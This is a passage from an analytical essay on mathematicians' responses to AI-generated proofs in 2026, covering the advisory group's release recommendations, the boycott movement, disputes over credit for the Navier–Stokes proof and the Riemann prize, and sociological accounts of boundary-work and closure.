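The statement calls on mathematicians, companies and society to address the problem urgently, but names no step that anyone should take. This probably made it easier to sign, but also means nobody can check whether a company has complied. Timothy Nguyen's rebuttal disputed the statement's idea of understanding, not its account of what AI can do.

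### Advice or a boycott

On 21 September OpenAI announced that a model it had begun training in late August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to inform the field.

It had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. With its agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI lists nine unpaid members, including Gowers, Hairer, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten.

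Hairer expected criticism for joining. He thought AI companies would use the group's advice for publicity, but that it made no sense to refuse on principle to talk to them. He argued that mathematicians who wouldn't say how to publish AI results properly could hardly complain when companies did it badly. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested.

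The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026). It asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and says companies that already have significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. The group claims the support of "a clear plurality" of those who replied, which may be less than half.

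OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice, but it followed only some of that advice.

| What the advisory group asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Called it important to continue |
| Put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while it looked for alternatives |
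| For every result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve and how people chose them | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete formal proofs for about 42% of the papers |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, and let independent institutions distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

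The statistics on attempted problems were the most useful concession for judging the model, because a solve rate can't be calculated without them.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) wanted mathematicians to stop cooperating altogether. It had announced its founding on 12 September, aiming to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Members must publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, of whom 654 used no AI in their research, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). About a third had therefore made only the two compulsory promises, although the headline presents all 1,008 as refusing OpenAI's AI.

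The day after the October release, the association condemned it in the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The statement called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It conceded nothing about capability, describing the manuscripts only as "purporting to contain solutions", which was reasonable after one day, when hardly anyone had read them. The association rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advanced mathematics, but it did not argue that the proofs were wrong, and it could have made the same objection even if every proof was correct.

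The association also accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise. This is half right, because the group did ask companies to stop testing problems on unreleased models, but it also asked them to publish the results they had. A company that followed both requests would have released its manuscripts and stopped testing. Some specialists, such as Roman Sauer, thought much more highly of the work than the association did.

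### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Complaints about credit had begun in August, when OpenAI's model constructed the first group known not to be sofic. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio argues that two earlier papers show people were not stuck on the problem. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit those papers in their own paper, but that the company did not do so in its publicity. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. If people were already making progress, the model's lead over them was smaller than the announcement suggested.

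The Navier–Stokes dispute was more serious because it concerned unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem for about a year with help from AI. Live Science reported Buckmaster's account that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

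Both sides agree that a rumour played a part. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company tried the problem because of "rumors on the internet" that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. OpenAI says in its write-up that it began work on 1 September, after hearing that two such problems had been resolved, and later realised the rumour was related to Alpöge. Woit could find no such rumour online before 4 September. This leaves the source of the rumour unexplained, but doesn't show that anyone passed on the method.

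The proof is correct either way, but the answer matters for judging the model because, by Gowers's measure of difficulty, even a short hint can save most of the search. Buckmaster said he was told that the model had received only the problem statement. If so, the run is strong evidence of what AI can do alone. If the method had reached OpenAI and someone had passed it to the model, the run would be much weaker evidence. Even the rumour alone was useful, because it suggested that AI could solve a Millennium problem and that millions of dollars of computing might not be wasted.

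Woit proposed that mathematicians borrow a rule from experimental science and publish their proofs with an account of how they used AI, including the prompts and when they gave them. One reader objected that nobody asks people to account for their inspiration. Another complained that Alpöge had not published prompts or transcripts for the Jacobian counterexample either. Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to know what the new tools were doing so that they could decide how to deal with them, and that he was not asking for reproducibility. About three weeks later, the advisory group asked for much the same disclosures.

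### The prize for the Riemann hypothesis

The Clay Mathematics Institute may have to make a formal decision about credit. In early December it had not decided who, if anyone, should get the $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, according to *Math*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI.

The institute has time to decide, because its rules require a solution to be published and then to gain general acceptance over at least two years. When its founders wrote the rules, they could assume that mathematicians would accept a proof after people had read it, but mathematicians have accepted this one because several programs checked it.

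Even a purely human proof can lead to a dispute over credit. Nobody doubted Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture when the institute offered him the prize in 2010, but he turned it down, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton had contributed just as much.

The institute could pay Alpöge the whole prize and treat Claude as a tool, as the Leiden group recommends, even if Claude did most of the work. If it refuses because no human found the decisive steps, it will be conceding that a machine did. Either way, someone would still have to go through the record of how Alpöge and Claude worked together to determine how much Claude contributed.

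### Subtracting what AI can do

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo of Renmin University of China proposes that evaluators of ordinary papers subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and credit people only for what is left, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it decisively or creating a concept. They would do this even if the author did the work by hand. Guo argues that nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from the way a paper is written, so evaluators should hold every paper to the same baseline.

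Guo's rule measures people against AI, the reverse of a superhuman claim, and its result depends heavily on the date. Suppose an author spends a year on a proof whose key lemma no public model can find, and a new model finds it the week before a hiring committee meets. The author then loses credit for the lemma, although the paper hasn't changed. The committee would also have to decide how much computing to allow and how much of the finished paper to show the model, since a precise statement of the lemma is itself a large hint.

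Guo and Gowers might agree today that a person who explains an AI's proof deserves credit, because good explanations still take human work. They would disagree once models explained proofs better than people do. Guo's rule would then remove the explainer's credit, while Gowers compares that credit to the gratitude readers feel for a beautiful textbook. Gowers acknowledges that a future model might write such a textbook too.

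Neither Gowers's approach nor Guo's fits the Leiden recommendation that credit stay with humans. For the unit distance disproof, the Leiden group would emphasise the collective human labour behind the model's result. Gowers would credit nobody with the solution. Under Guo's rule, once models of that standard became ordinary tools, people could get credit for posing the problem but not for proving the answer.

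### The Caltech Mathathon

In August, a few students at the California Institute of Technology asked Anthropic for $1 million of computing credits. They expected an offer of about $50,000, but Anthropic agreed to the full amount and OpenAI pledged to match it, Quanta Magazine reported. The students planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to solve open conjectures and build new theories.

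Tasmin Chu, a graduate student there, drafted an open letter asking them to suspend the event. The signatories feared that AI companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates and that the event would produce a flood of poor mathematics. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, said that about 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter and another 2,000 people applied to take part or judge.

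Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got the two sides to talk. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results instead. OpenAI abruptly dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. The trading firm XTX Markets and a nonprofit led by Tao stepped in with support. The revised plan gave teams 40 hours to work on a published list of problems. Some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors.

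Neither side had to change its mind about what AI can do. Under the first plan, a company could have advertised every solved conjecture as a success for its model. The theorems in the second plan are already known, so a team succeeds only if its proof is better for readers than the old one. The new goal also makes the event less useful as a test of whether AI is superhuman, because it is much harder to judge which of two proofs is clearer than to check whether a conjecture has been solved.

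### Whether the argument changed its subject

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary-work in 1983 for the way scientists describe science to set it apart from something else, often to protect their authority, funding or independence. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed the practical usefulness of science when he compared it with religion, and its pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were true of some science, and Tyndall chose the one that suited each comparison.

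Much of what mathematicians did in 2026 fits this idea. The Leiden group lists the autonomy of mathematics among the values it wants to preserve, and asks governments to rely on experts, including mathematicians. Both declarations emphasise human understanding, the part of mathematics where people had most reason to think they were irreplaceable. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Michael Harris (2026) says the discipline's primary goal is to expand human understanding. Tristan Buckmaster, whose work depended heavily on AI, told the November panel at MIT that mathematics needs human understanding to be important, as Chu reported.

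But a description that serves someone's interests can still be accurate, and Thurston had put understanding first in 1994, when no machine threatened his job. Boundary-work also usually keeps a rival out, whereas the medallists acknowledged that AI was solving major problems. Boundary-work explains why mathematicians chose to emphasise understanding when they did, but it gives no reason to think they were wrong to value it.

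Pointing out what AI cannot do can also encourage developers to attempt it. Gowers observed in July that when a company produces something impressive, mathematicians tend to reply that it does X but not Y, and the companies "then feel challenged to do Y".

Another sociologist, Harry Collins, studied how scientific controversies end, a process he called closure. From 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but other laboratories failed to repeat his results. To know whether a detector worked, physicists needed to know whether there were waves for it to find, but they could learn that only from a working detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that the experiments alone could not have ended the dispute, and that physicists' judgements of one another's competence and the forceful arguments of Weber's critics helped end it.

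Mathematicians could judge AI's proofs without first agreeing on whose judgement to trust, because Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof no matter who wrote it or what anyone thinks of AI. That helped to settle within a few months whether AI can solve major problems. No comparable check exists for theories. Mathematicians need reliable judges to find out whether an AI system builds good theories, but they usually identify reliable judges by their ability to recognise good theories, which is circular. Gowers doubts that mathematicians even share a standard of significance, since two of them can reach very different judgements without either being clearly wrong.

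The collective argument therefore moved part of the way from what AI can do towards what mathematics is for. In June the Leiden group put unreliable proofs first among its worries, while in September the medallists started from the premise that AI solves major problems. The Leiden group already counted understanding among its values in June, so mathematicians gave more weight to an existing value rather than inventing one in response to AI's successes. It is still unclear whether AI can build theories, and the Navier–Stokes dispute leaves open how much a model did alone. Prize committees, journal editors and hiring panels will have to make decisions that depend on both questions, probably before anyone has a good test for either.
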